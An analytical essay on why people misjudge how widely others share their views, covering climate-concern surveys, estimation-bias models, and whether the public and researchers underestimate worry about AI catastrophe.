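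People can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything, so the 69% may overstate how many would actually contribute. Their answers are still somewhat informative. In a separate American sample, people who said they would contribute 1% of their income gave 43% more to a climate charity than people who said they would not. But a newer German and American study, *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026), found a large gap between stated willingness and donations. In one of its surveys, 37% of participants said they were willing to give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and 4% did so when they had the chance. Participants guessed that about 34% would be willing, which was nearly right, and that 23% would donate, which was far too high.

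### Officials

Politicians and their advisers misjudge what the public thinks, even though they have good reason to know and see more polling than most people. In August 2016, Mildenberger and Tingley asked just over a hundred staff members of the US Congress how many Americans wanted the government to regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Staff who favoured regulation gave higher estimates than staff who opposed it, but both groups guessed too low.

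At the 2024 United Nations Environment Assembly, researchers asked 191 attendees what percentage of the world's population would say they were willing to give 1% of their salary to help fix climate change. The average answer was 37%, compared with the 69% from the 125-country survey, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers find policymakers underestimate public support for climate action* (2025). The attendees included politicians and staff of international organisations, but the researchers could confirm only that at least 24 of them, about one in eight, were active negotiators, so the headline's term "policymakers" fits the group loosely. The university also says the attendees were about as far off as the general public, despite knowing more about climate change. That comparison is rough, because the attendees guessed about the whole world and the public had guessed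 about their own countries.

A larger study, *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain* (Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues, 2026), surveyed German politicians, from town councillors to members of the national parliament. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers emailed 6,074 politicians and received 1,599 usable responses. The invitation mentioned only "trends in German society", to avoid attracting people with a special interest in the climate. Staff may have filled in some of the questionnaires, so the researchers call the respondents "politicians/legislative offices".

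The respondents estimated how many of 100 Germans would give 1% of their household income, and Sevincer and colleagues compared the estimates with two samples of the German public. The estimates were 29 points below the share who said yes in a new online survey of 1,034 people, and 56 points below the share among the 1,000 Germans whom Gallup had interviewed for the 125-country survey. Although both samples answered the same question, their results differed by about 27 points, which is as large as the worldwide perception gap.

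The reason for this difference is unclear. People may be more willing to say yes to an interviewer than in an online survey, or Germans may have become less willing to pay between the two surveys. In the United States, an online survey and Gallup's telephone interviews produced similar shares, so the survey method does not always matter this much. In Germany, at least, much of the apparent gap depends on which poll is used for the "actual" share.

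One German result does not depend on that choice. When estimating how many people would pay, the politicians and their offices guessed about 15 points lower than ordinary Germans in the online survey did. Politicians and offices from every party also underestimated public acceptance of climate taxes and climate laws, but they judged acceptance of information campaigns correctly. In a Belgian study that Sevincer and colleagues describe, local politicians underestimated support for five of six climate policies but not for a tax on meat, which few people wanted.

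### Which questions measured worry

Zanin presents the result from 125 countries as evidence that people underestimate each other's climate concern, but it measured willingness to pay. A person can worry a great deal about the climate and be unable to spare 1% of her income. Support for policies doesn't establish concern either, since someone might favour solar power on public land because it is cheap. Mildenberger and Tingley asked about policies and about belief in global warming, but a person can believe that the world is warming without being troubled by it.

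Only two of the questions come close to the one about AI. One is the item on worry in the survey by Sparkman and colleagues, where the gap was 23 points. For the other, Sevincer and colleagues asked Germans to rate from 1 to 7 how problematic they found behaviour that damages the climate, and how problematic the average person found it. On average, the public guessed 0.63 points too low, and the politicians and their offices guessed 0.54 points too low. The second difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the samples. As with the Princeton drinking studies, averages on a scale cannot show whether people mistook a majority for a minority.

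Sparkman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which college students and online volunteers also underestimated other people's concern about climate change. But the evidence that people across a whole nation mistake a worried majority for a minority comes largely from one question in a survey of Americans in spring 2021. The many findings that people underestimate support for climate policies make that result more believable. However, asking Americans to estimate support for regulating AI would not test whether they underestimate worry about AI catastrophe.

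### Silence and the cause of the gap

These surveys offer little evidence that low estimates keep people quiet. Milligan reports that in the German and American study, people who discussed climate change more often also gave higher estimates of public support. But those conversations may have raised their estimates by showing them how many others agree. Sparkman and colleagues argue that low estimates discourage discussion and increase the pressure to conform, but they rely on other research for this.

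In the survey of 125 countries, people who thought more others would contribute were more likely to contribute themselves. Each additional percentage point in a person's estimate was associated with a 0.46-percentage-point higher probability of contributing. This fits conditional cooperation, in which people are readier to contribute when they expect others to. But the false consensus effect would produce the same pattern, because people who are willing to contribute would assume that others are too. A single survey can't show whether the estimate or the willingness came first, so experiments that give some people the true figure are a better test.

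The surveys also don't establish what causes the gap. Sparkman and colleagues found differences of only one to three points between states and between levels of education, while every demographic group they examined guessed at least 20 points too low. Whatever causes most of the gap must therefore affect nearly everyone. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that people's picture of public opinion may be years out of date. The University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* suggests another possible cause, a general tendency to guess too close to the middle when estimating any percentage. This tendency would explain why people underestimate large majorities, but it does not easily explain why the average guess was also too low in the 11 of 125 countries where no more than half of the people were willing to give 1% of their income.

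## Why people misjudge how many others agree with them

Few people know the polls, so a person asked what percentage of Americans worry about climate change has to estimate it. She might start with what she has heard people say, adjust for her friends not being typical, and treat her own opinion as a clue to everyone else's. Then she has to turn a vague impression into a number, and if she is unsure she may pick a cautious one. She can make a mistake at any of these steps, but not every kind of mistake can make a majority look like a minority. Americans on average estimated that 43% of the country worried about climate change, when 66% did.

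### What people see and hear

People can't observe opinions directly, so they infer them from what others say and do. This leaves out anyone who says nothing. According to an article on the website of the energy trade association EIC, a former British MP told researchers that there may have been a silent majority for wind farms, but "all I ever heard from was people objecting to them". The MP suspected that the objectors were unrepresentative but could not tell from this how many supporters there were.

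A small but vocal group can also seem larger than it is. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) report three studies of 1,090 Americans, whose guesses were consistently far too high. A likely reason is that readers see posts and not the people behind them, so they can mistake many posts by one user for posts by many users.

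Visibility doesn't explain every such error. *Socializing social sampling models* compared the behavior of about a hundred first-year psychology students with their beliefs about how their fellow students behaved. The students overestimated how much others drank and, early in the academic year, underestimated how many hours others studied. Visibility could explain both errors if students drink in company and study alone. Later in the year, however, they also overestimated studying, which had presumably not become much more visible.

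People also know that their own acquaintances may be unusual. According to the social sampling model, a theory of how people judge populations, they estimate how common something is from their contacts, but only to the extent that they think those contacts are representative. Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, tested this on estimates of racial diversity. They asked 866 Americans what share of their social circle, neighbourhood, city, state and country were people of colour, and compared the answers about places with census figures.

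White respondents who had people of colour among their contacts were more likely than other white respondents to overestimate the share of people of colour in their neighbourhood and city. This difference almost disappeared in estimates for the whole country. National overestimates were more closely associated with how often respondents saw news about people of colour. Overestimation was also more common for states and the country than for neighbourhoods and cities.

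So when people judge a whole nation, the news may matter more than their friends. But these are correlations, and someone who already thinks a group is large may notice more news about it. Race is also easier to see than worry. Experiments on conspiracy theories give better evidence that exposure changes estimates. Dolan (2026) reports in *People who believe conspiracy theories overestimate how many others agree* that reading a conspiracy theory raised people's estimates of how many others believed it. In one experiment, statistics showing how few people believed the theories also made participants less inclined to believe them.

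Sparkman and colleagues point out that American news coverage historically gave people who deny climate change a disproportionate amount of time. If reading about a belief makes it seem more common, such coverage would lead people to overestimate how many others deny climate change. News is more likely than friends to explain an error that nearly everyone makes, because millions of people see the same coverage, while worried people probably have worried friends. But regular users of every kind of outlet were about equally wrong, so a few biased outlets can't be the cause.

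Sparkman and colleagues also suggest that people's picture of public opinion is out of date. This is most plausible when opinion has changed recently but laws have not, because people then see few concrete signs of the change. *The accuracy of gist*, however, argues that people judge the direction and relative strength of social change well, even though they are bad at estimating percentages. Both could be true, since a person may know that worry about the climate has grown and still put the share of people who worry at 43%.

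### Projecting one's own view

People also use themselves as evidence of what others think, which helps to explain the false consensus effect. Steiner, Landwehr and Harms (2025) call this effect well established in *False consensus beliefs and populist attitudes*. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* examined how differently people understand the same words, including the names of animals and politicians, and asked participants how many others would answer as they had. Across most levels of actual agreement, participants expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

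Projection can produce a perception gap without any help from the news. Suppose 73% of a population hold some view, and everyone assumes that two thirds of other people agree with them. Those who hold the view guess 67%, and those who don't guess 33%. The average guess is then

0.73 × 67% + 0.27 × 33% = 58%,

which is 15 points too low. If only 27% hold the view, the same assumption gives an average guess of 42%, which is 15 points too high. Projection by both sides therefore makes large groups look smaller and small groups look larger. It can't make a majority look like a minority, however, because the larger camp's guesses always outweigh the smaller camp's.

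Projection also can't explain why people who hold a majority view guess so low. Very liberal Americans underestimated climate worry and policy support by 22 points on average. Projection should have raised their estimates, so something else must have lowered them by more. Sparkman and colleagues suggest the false uniqueness effect, since earlier research found that many liberals think their opinions are rarer than they are. That names the pattern but doesn't explain why liberals would think so.

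A study with language models has revived the case for projection. Gallup had asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to climate action, and to guess how many others would. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models, all since superseded, to predict the average guess in each country. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most accurate. When it was given only the names of the countries, its predictions were off by an average of 7.6 percentage points. The average error fell to 5.4 points when the researchers added the share of people in each country who were willing to pay. With fuller information, the model did about as well as statistical models fitted to the survey data.

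In the survey, the share willing to pay was also the best predictor of a country's average guess. Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that people project their own willingness onto others, with a systematic downward bias, and that the better language models captured this. But the pattern across countries has other possible explanations. Guesses would also be higher in more willing countries if people had some idea of what their compatriots think, or if they knew the true share but adjusted their guesses towards a middle value. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the guesses of willing and unwilling people within the same country. Projection also doesn't explain the downward bias, and a language model's ability to predict that bias doesn't identify its cause.

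### The pull towards a middle value

Even someone with perfectly balanced information might misestimate the size of a group because she is unsure of it. People who are unsure move their estimates towards the size they expect of groups in general, which Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, call uncertainty-based rescaling. They compare this to estimating the height of an unfamiliar tree species. If the first three trees a person sees are exceptionally tall, she should suspect that the species is tall, but also that she happened to see three unusual specimens. A sensible guess therefore lies between the height of those three and that of an ordinary tree.

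They turn the idea into a formula, using evidence that people think about proportions as odds. The odds of a share p are p/(1 − p), so a share of 73% has odds of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The formula is:

logit(estimate) = g × logit(true share) + (1 − g) × logit(prior)

The prior is the share a person would expect if she knew nothing about the particular group. The weight g, between 0 and 1, is how much she relies on her information about it. With g = 1 she reports the true share, and with g = 0 she reports only the prior. Landy and colleagues write γ for g and δ for the odds of the prior. With those symbols and p for the true share, the estimated share is:

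estimate = δ^(1−γ) p^γ / (δ^(1−γ) p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With g = 0.5 and a prior of 50%, a true share of 73% becomes an estimate of 62%. The logit of the true share is 0.99 and the logit of the prior is 0, so the logit of the estimate is about 0.50. By the same steps, a true share of 27% becomes an estimate of 38%. Both estimates are 11 points off, even though the person making them has accurate information and no prejudice about either group.

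The formula fits people's estimates of population facts well. Landy and colleagues applied it to two surveys. In one, 11,527 people in 14 countries had estimated the size of groups in their country, such as Christians, unemployed people and people over 65. Average guesses were too high for small groups and too low for large ones on 95 of 98 items. The guesses typically differed from the true figures by 17 percentage points, and from the formula's predictions by 6. In the other survey, 38,339 Europeans had estimated the share of immigrants in their countries. Their guesses typically differed from the true figures by 9 points, and from the formula's predictions by 5.

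Accounting for the pull towards the middle can even reverse the apparent direction of a bias. People in all 14 countries overestimated the number of immigrants, in some cases eightfold, but in most countries their guesses were still lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. So if anything about immigration in particular distorted these estimates, it lowered them, although commentators often blame such overestimates on fear or the media.

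Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) extended this result in *Quirks of cognition*. They analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found that rescaling explained the errors far better than biases about particular groups did. Few people are likely to have strong feelings about who owns a washing machine, yet people made the same kind of error when estimating how many Americans own one or have a valid passport.

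The value g = 0.5 is only an illustration. Americans told YouGov that 21% of adults are transgender, when the true figure was 0.6%. With a prior of 50%, this error implies a g of about 0.26, meaning that people relied much more on the prior than on what they knew about the group.

The good fit is limited evidence for the formula. The formula describes how one person makes an estimate, but Landy and colleagues had only averages for the 14-country survey, and averages of many people's answers need not follow the same curve. The researchers don't claim that their formula is better than similar ones. Symmetrical projection, as in the two-thirds example above, would also make large groups look smaller and small groups look larger.

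### Why this cannot turn a majority into a minority

If the true share is above 50%, shrinkage towards 50% can't pull the estimate below 50%. On the logit scale, the true share is positive and a 50% prior is zero, and a weighted average of the two can't be negative. Random errors in people's information don't bring the average estimate below 50% either, if they are equally likely in both directions on the logit scale.

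An average estimate of 40% for a view that 73% hold must therefore have another source. One possible source is a low prior. With g = 0.5, the prior would have to be about 14%. If people relied less on their information, with g = 0.25, it would have to be 29%. For any g, the prior must be below 40%, because the estimate always lies between the truth and the prior. The table shows the estimates these two priors produce for other shares when g is 0.5.

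| True share | Estimate with a prior of 50% | Estimate with a prior of 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 12% |
| 27% | 38% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 73% | 62% | 40% |
| 90% | 75% | 55% |

The other possible explanation is that people's information is wrong. With g = 0.5 and a prior of 50%, someone who has the impression that 31% hold the view will also put the figure at 40%. Landy and colleagues acknowledge that the formula allows for this if the mistaken impression replaces the true share. A single average can't show whether a low prior or a false impression produced it.

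A low prior can be reasonable. The average size of all possible groups is exactly 50%, because every group has a complement (people who own a car, people who don't), but Landy and colleagues note that people may think and hear about minorities more often, which would make the typical group seem smaller. Low reference points can also pull estimates down. In a 2025 experiment with 3,906 Americans, YouGov showed half of them a short text about what percentages mean, with 3% and 20% as examples. Those who saw the text generally gave lower estimates than those who didn't. This improved their guesses about transgender people and gun owners but worsened their guesses about pet owners and car owners, which were already too low. Someone who associates opinion about the climate with a small number she once read might make the same kind of error.

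People may overestimate how often they have seen rare things because rare things attract attention and stay in memory. Kardosh and Sklar (2026) propose this explanation in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, a reply to Guay and colleagues. In their experiments, participants saw sets of faces and judged how many were Black. When 45% were Black, the average estimate was above 50%. Kardosh and Sklar argue that rescaling alone can't explain this result, because a prior for minorities can't be above 50%.

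They also found that participants overestimated Black faces more than white faces when each made up 25% of the set, which suggests that a group's place in society matters. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, had already disputed a social interpretation of that experiment, pointing out that people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones. The argument about the 50% line doesn't depend on who is right.

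People who dismiss climate change could be a conspicuous minority of this kind. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, which covers 11 countries, partly supports this. People in every country overestimated how common sceptical views were. In seven countries, they also underestimated how many people believe climate change is mainly caused by humans, by between 1 point in Canada and 12 in Brazil. In the other four, they overestimated it, by as much as 17 points in China. Conspicuous sceptics might explain the underestimates, but they don't easily explain the overestimate in China.

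### Five surveys in Germany and the United States

Tiede, Maur and Betsch ran the most direct test of rescaling on climate opinion, in a study Milligan describes. They conducted five surveys in 2024 and 2025 with more than 5,000 people in total. Most earlier work had compared what people say with what others think they say. The three researchers also gave participants chances to act, which let them examine guesses about rare behaviour.

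In the first survey, about donations to WWF, participants guessed that about 34% would be willing to donate (37% were) and that 23% would donate (4% did). They seem to have trusted promises too much. Their guesses imply that about two thirds of willing people would donate, but the real figure was about one in nine.

Shrinkage towards 50% can explain why people overestimated the 4%, but it should also have made them overestimate the 37%, which they slightly underestimated. A lower prior can explain both errors, and the formula reproduces the two guesses with a prior of 33% and g of about 0.2. This doesn't test the formula, because choosing two values can always fit two guesses. But when 66% of Americans worried about climate change, the same values predict that they would estimate 40%, close to their actual estimate of 43%. A perception gap of that size could therefore be ordinary estimation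 error, provided that people start from a third rather than a half.

In the second survey, participants read about a constitutional complaint, led by Greenpeace, that demanded stricter climate policies from the German government. They said whether they would join as claimants or donate, were given the chance to do so, and then guessed how many others had said they would and how many actually did. The University of Erfurt reports that participants in the research significantly overestimated how many people were politically active or gave money for the climate.

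The third survey covered more kinds of behaviour. Participants could do a tedious online task in which each completed page earned money for WWF, and they guessed how many pages others had completed. They also reported their own habits and support for eight climate policies, and estimated other people's. They underestimated support for popular policies and overestimated support for unpopular, restrictive ones. They also underestimated how many people had common habits and overestimated how many made rarer personal choices.

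Tiede and his colleagues explain this as regression to the mean, their term for the pull of estimates towards the middle. Their evidence counts against the idea that people simply think nobody else cares about the climate, since that would make them underestimate support for unpopular policies too. It doesn't rule out projection, which also pulls average guesses towards the middle. Participants who were active on climate change or followed more news about it gave higher estimates across the board.

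In the fourth and fifth surveys, the researchers told one group that 4% of participants had donated, another that 68% were willing to contribute, and a third nothing. They then asked everyone about supporting WWF and gave them a chance to donate. According to Milligan, people who heard the 68% figure said they were more willing to donate, while those who heard the 4% figure were no more willing than the third group to discuss climate change, sign petitions or donate. Neither message had an obvious effect on actual donations.

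The University of Erfurt instead reports that correction did not increase willingness to donate money. The two reports agree only if the university meant actual donations by that. The small number of donors also limits these results, because a modest change is hard to detect if only about one person in 25 gives anything. Tiede told Milligan that more people might have acted if they had been given more time and a choice of where to give. Mauro Bertolotti, a social psychologist who did not take part, doubted that such simplified measures reflect how people decide to donate to an environmental cause.

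Rescaling could be one reason a correction fails. Landy and colleagues point out that if someone has the right impression of a group's size but translates it badly into a percentage, telling her the correct percentage may be almost useless, because it adds nothing to what she already believed.

### Social illusion or ordinary estimation error

Researchers disagree about how much of the perception gap comes from beliefs about other people in particular, rather than from general errors in estimation. Sparkman and colleagues call the gap a false social reality and look for its causes in politics, local opinion and news. Tiede told Milligan that it isn't due to "ignorance or bias" and that "people are just not good at making good estimations". His published position is more cautious. The University of Erfurt quotes him as saying that only part of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance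 could come from general thought processes.

Shrinkage towards 50% could at most have lowered the average estimate of climate worry from 66% to 50%, which is 16 of the 23 points. With g = 0.5, it would account for only 8. At least 7 points therefore need another explanation, including the drop below 50% that makes a majority look like a minority. Many of the guesses also clustered around 25%, which is hard to explain as caution about a majority. But people make similar errors about washing machines, so silence or the media probably don't explain all 23 points either.

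Better surveys could separate the explanations. The simplest would ask half the respondents how many people are worried and the other half how many are not. Suppose 73% are worried and the first half guess 40% on average. If people mistakenly believe that most others are unworried about this particular issue, the second half should guess about 60%, and the two averages would add up to about 100%. If people instead start from a prior of 14% for any group, the second half should guess only about 20%, as in the table, and the averages would add up to about 60%.

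Researchers could also ask the same respondents to estimate the size of groups that nobody has reason to hide from or fear, such as car owners and passport holders. Those answers would show how strongly each person's estimates shift towards the middle, and whether their estimate of how many people worry is higher or lower than that pattern predicts. This rescaling should be strongest among people who say they are unsure. Asking people for their own view would show whether they project it onto others.

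Asking whether more people are worried or unworried would avoid much of the trouble with percentages. *The accuracy of gist* draws on a distinction between knowing absolute values, which people are often bad at, and knowing which of two things is larger, which they are surprisingly good at. Someone who estimates that 43% of people are worried but says that most people are worried has only a weak grasp of percentages, whereas someone who says that most people are unworried has misjudged the public.

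Landy and colleagues leave open whether people act on the number they give in a survey or on the impression behind it. If people act on the impression, a perception gap that appears only when they turn it into a percentage would give them no reason to keep quiet.

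## Whether people underestimate concern about AI

No published survey appears to have asked people how many others worry that AI could end humanity, so nobody knows whether Americans underestimate how common this worry is. The nearest evidence comes from small professional groups. In 2022, language technology researchers predicted almost exactly how many of their colleagues considered an AI catastrophe plausible. This result may not hold for the general public, but it is a reason not to assume that the climate findings carry over to AI.

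### Surveys that come close

Asking people how risky AI is for others doesn't measure how worried they think others are. In results published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 23% of Americans saw generative AI, such as ChatGPT, as very or extremely risky for themselves, and 32% saw it as that risky for the average American. The second figure reflects how much danger respondents think other people are in, and someone may think her neighbours are in danger precisely because they aren't worried.

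For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers asked 671 AI specialists why other people worry about future risks from AI. About 55% thought that misunderstandings of AI research explained these concerns to a large extent or almost entirely. This result doesn't show how common the specialists thought the worry was.

Published polls of lawmakers and their staff seem to cover only the respondents' own opinions. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% of congressional staff favour combining federal and state regulation of AI. *How new issues become polarized* draws on a survey of state legislators' attitudes to AI. Neither survey shows whether lawmakers and their staff know how many voters are worried.

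One registered trial in Australia measures second-order beliefs about AI, but mainly about its use. The researchers planned to ask university students what percentage of their peers use generative AI, and what their peers and future employers think of it. In a second stage, they would show half the participants the true figures on use. When they revised the registration in August 2025, they had not settled the details of the second stage, which were to depend on the results of the first. Even complete results would reveal little about fear for human survival, since students may disapprove of chatbots simply because they regard using them as cheating.

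### What language researchers thought of one another

Natural language processing, or NLP, is the branch of computer science behind chatbots and machine translation. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people in the field from May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements and predicted what percentage of active NLP researchers would agree. The results cover 327 respondents who had co-written at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years.

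The statement about catastrophe was that it is plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a disaster this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". In the published version of the study, Michael and colleagues (2023) report that 36% agreed and that the average prediction of that share was 37%. The table compares this with some other statements. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks, but respondents could use their own definition.

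| Statement | Actual share who agreed | Average prediction | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% | −1 point |
| AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a priority for the field | 58% | 56% | 2 points |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | 16 points |
| Governments should regulate NLP | 41% | 35% | 6 points |
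| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% | 19 points |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% | −30 points |

These researchers made no large error about how many of their colleagues worried about catastrophe, though they did on other questions. They thought only a minority shared the widespread doubts about their field's scientific value, and that nearly half their colleagues believed in scaling, when only about one in six did. Their average prediction of support for regulation was 6 points too low, and 31% of respondents expected no more than a fifth of their colleagues to support it.

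Most of the errors fit a tendency to guess too close to the middle, which also affects people's estimates of facts about a population. A majority agreed with 20 of the 32 statements, and the average prediction was too low for 19 of these and correct for the other. A minority agreed with 10 statements, and the average prediction was too high for 7 of them. Michael and colleagues suggest that predictions may have drifted towards 50% because respondents were unsure, but they also consider it possible that social media amplifies controversy.

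By that logic, respondents should have overestimated how many people agreed with the statement about catastrophe. If they had given equal weight to their information and a starting guess of 50%, their average prediction would have been 43% rather than 37%. Something may have lowered their predictions slightly. But the average prediction was 47% for another statement that 36% agreed with, and 38% for one that 37% agreed with, so the prediction for catastrophe isn't unusual.

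An accurate average can also hide poor individual guesses. Respondents chose from five ranges, such as 20–40%, and the analysis used the midpoint of each chosen range, so a one-point difference is meaningless. Across all the statements, even the most accurate group, respondents who said they were "slightly confident" in their predictions, were off by 18.5 points on average. Those who were "completely confident" were off by 20.9. Some researchers who feared catastrophe may have thought that almost no one in the field agreed with them, while others thought that most did.

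The actual share is uncertain too. The 327 respondents made up about 5% of active NLP researchers, and people in the United States were overrepresented. Agreement about catastrophe also varied by group, at 46% among women and 53% among people from underrepresented minorities. Some respondents said the comparison to nuclear war was too extreme and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Finding a catastrophe plausible is also different from worrying about it. Almost a quarter of respondents both considered such a catastrophe plausible and expected NLP research to benefit the world.

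### Communities that talk about AI risk

Even people who often discuss AI risk can misjudge one another's views on it. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues generally did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making progress in alignment. In both cases, they overestimated how alarmed the community was.

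AE Studio, the company behind that survey, asked similar questions of about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good. On a five-point scale of how promising they found work on AI risk, respondents gave an average rating of 3.84 but predicted that their community's average would be 4.43. The company noticed that funding for different causes matched these predictions better than it matched people's actual opinions. Members may have inferred the movement's views from what its largest funders paid for.

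Both samples were volunteers who answered posts on two online forums, and thinking a cause promising is different from being worried. Still, the effective altruists overestimated support for work on AI risk in their own community, which is known for that work. The general public has no such reputation, so people probably don't overestimate its concern in the same way. But the result shows that the direction of the error can depend on which views a group's most visible members hold.

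### Anecdotes of surprise

Several people have written that they were surprised by how concerned others were. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, called YouGov's 2023 figure of 46% "surprisingly high" in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. Its staff had worried for ten years about sounding like "sci fi" when they talked about existential risks from AI, and they now wondered whether they still needed to. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* had tried to predict how large a risk the respondents would see, and reported guessing "substantially lower" than the real results. A reader of the NLP survey had also expected fewer language researchers to take AGI seriously or to consider it catastrophic.

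These anecdotes are about a handful of people who follow the subject closely, and they are a biased selection because a reader who predicted a poll correctly has little reason to write about it. Still, in the NLP survey anecdote, an outsider underestimated the researchers' concern even though the researchers themselves had, on average, judged it well. A group's accuracy about its own members is therefore little evidence that outsiders judge them accurately.

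### Which group people have in mind

When people wonder whether others share their worry about AI, they may be thinking of their friends, their country or experts. These groups can differ so much that someone may judge one correctly and badly misjudge another. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the biosecurity adviser Melissa Hopkins said she was surprised that 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development. She had heard less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. She may have understood those people correctly and been wrong only in expecting national security specialists to share their views.

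AI researchers' views are especially important because people may look to them to learn whether a fear of AI is reasonable. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, collected in June and July 2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

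That figure could make readers underestimate how many AI researchers fear extinction, because the question allowed only one main worry and so missed everyone who fears extinction but fears something else more. The categories also overlap. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists existential risk at 3.4% in its full table of answers, alignment and control at 4.0%, advanced AI at 2.0%, general fears about safety at 1.6% and human disempowerment at 1.0%. Together, these cover at most 12% of answers, and fewer if some answers fell into several categories.

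Asking AI researchers about probability gives a very different impression of their views. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half the AI researchers in another survey put the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar criticism, but their own survey also has limits, since only about 4% of the researchers they invited are in the final data and the answers are more than two years old.

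A guess that 20% of AI researchers worry about extinction would thus be far too high for the question about their main worry, but might be far too low for a question about whether they worry at all. Views also vary by specialty. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 29% of the experts who knew more about a central concept in AI safety believed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. People who picture "AI researchers" as safety specialists will therefore guess differently from people who picture engineers at a bank.

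Neither researchers nor the public talk mainly about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 British survey and found that both groups had chosen the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Someone who listens to either group will hear plenty of worry about AI but little about human survival, and could easily judge general unease about AI correctly while underestimating the fear of catastrophe.

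### Why the sign may depend on the question

The pull towards a prior lets us predict how people will misjudge opinion on AI, even without data on their guesses. If Americans have accurate impressions of how common different views are, they will still underestimate views that are more common than the prior and overestimate views that are less common.

The table applies this to four results from 2026 polls, using two sets of values. The first assumes a prior of 50% and gives it the same weight as people's information. The second assumes a prior of 33% and gives people's information a weight of 0.2. Those lower values reproduce the guesses about donations in the German and American climate research.

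| View | Actual share | Predicted guess, prior of 50% | Gap | Predicted guess, prior of 33% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | 62% | 11 points | 41% | 32 points |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 57% | 6 points | 39% | 24 points |
| Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% | 44% | −6 points | 34% | 4 points |
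| Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | 38% | −11 points | 32% | −5 points |

With either prior, people would underestimate how many Americans are concerned and overestimate how many think extinction is likely. Two newspapers could then accurately report opposite findings from the same survey. However, people would overestimate how many think extinction is likely only if the prior were above 27%. A prior of 14% would also make a 73% majority look like a minority, but people would then underestimate how many hold each of the four views.

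A modest underestimate of the 73% would therefore not be evidence of a false belief about AI in particular. Better evidence would be an average guess well below people's guesses about other views that 73% of Americans hold.

### Reasons to expect a smaller or larger gap than for climate

In 2021, Americans underestimated worry about climate change by 23 points. One reason to expect a smaller gap for AI is that the news in autumn 2026 included many poll results. Quinnipiac University Poll put the 73% in the title of its announcement, Landymore wrote that a majority of Americans were "terrified", and Fortune put an Associated Press poll result in its headline, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The coverage was also fairly consistent. Roser was surprised that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys he compared, despite their different wording.

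Publicity may do less to correct people's guesses than this suggests. Pollsters had published figures on climate worry for years before 2021, and people who followed the news still guessed far too low. Headlines about AI moving too fast also don't show how many people fear extinction, and many Americans have probably seen none of these stories.

Leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders describe the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" but now a more pressing concern. Warnings from prominent industry leaders could make the worry seem less eccentric, and so more common.

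AI also divides the political parties less than climate change does, at least in some respects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled several issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of both Democrats and Republicans answered "about the same", compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. If neither party's leaders are known for dismissing AI risk, people have less reason to assume that half the country dismisses it. But the question was about how well politicians would handle AI, not how much respondents worry about it, and YouGov's polling suggests that liberals' and conservatives' views on whether AI could cause human extinction have since diverged.

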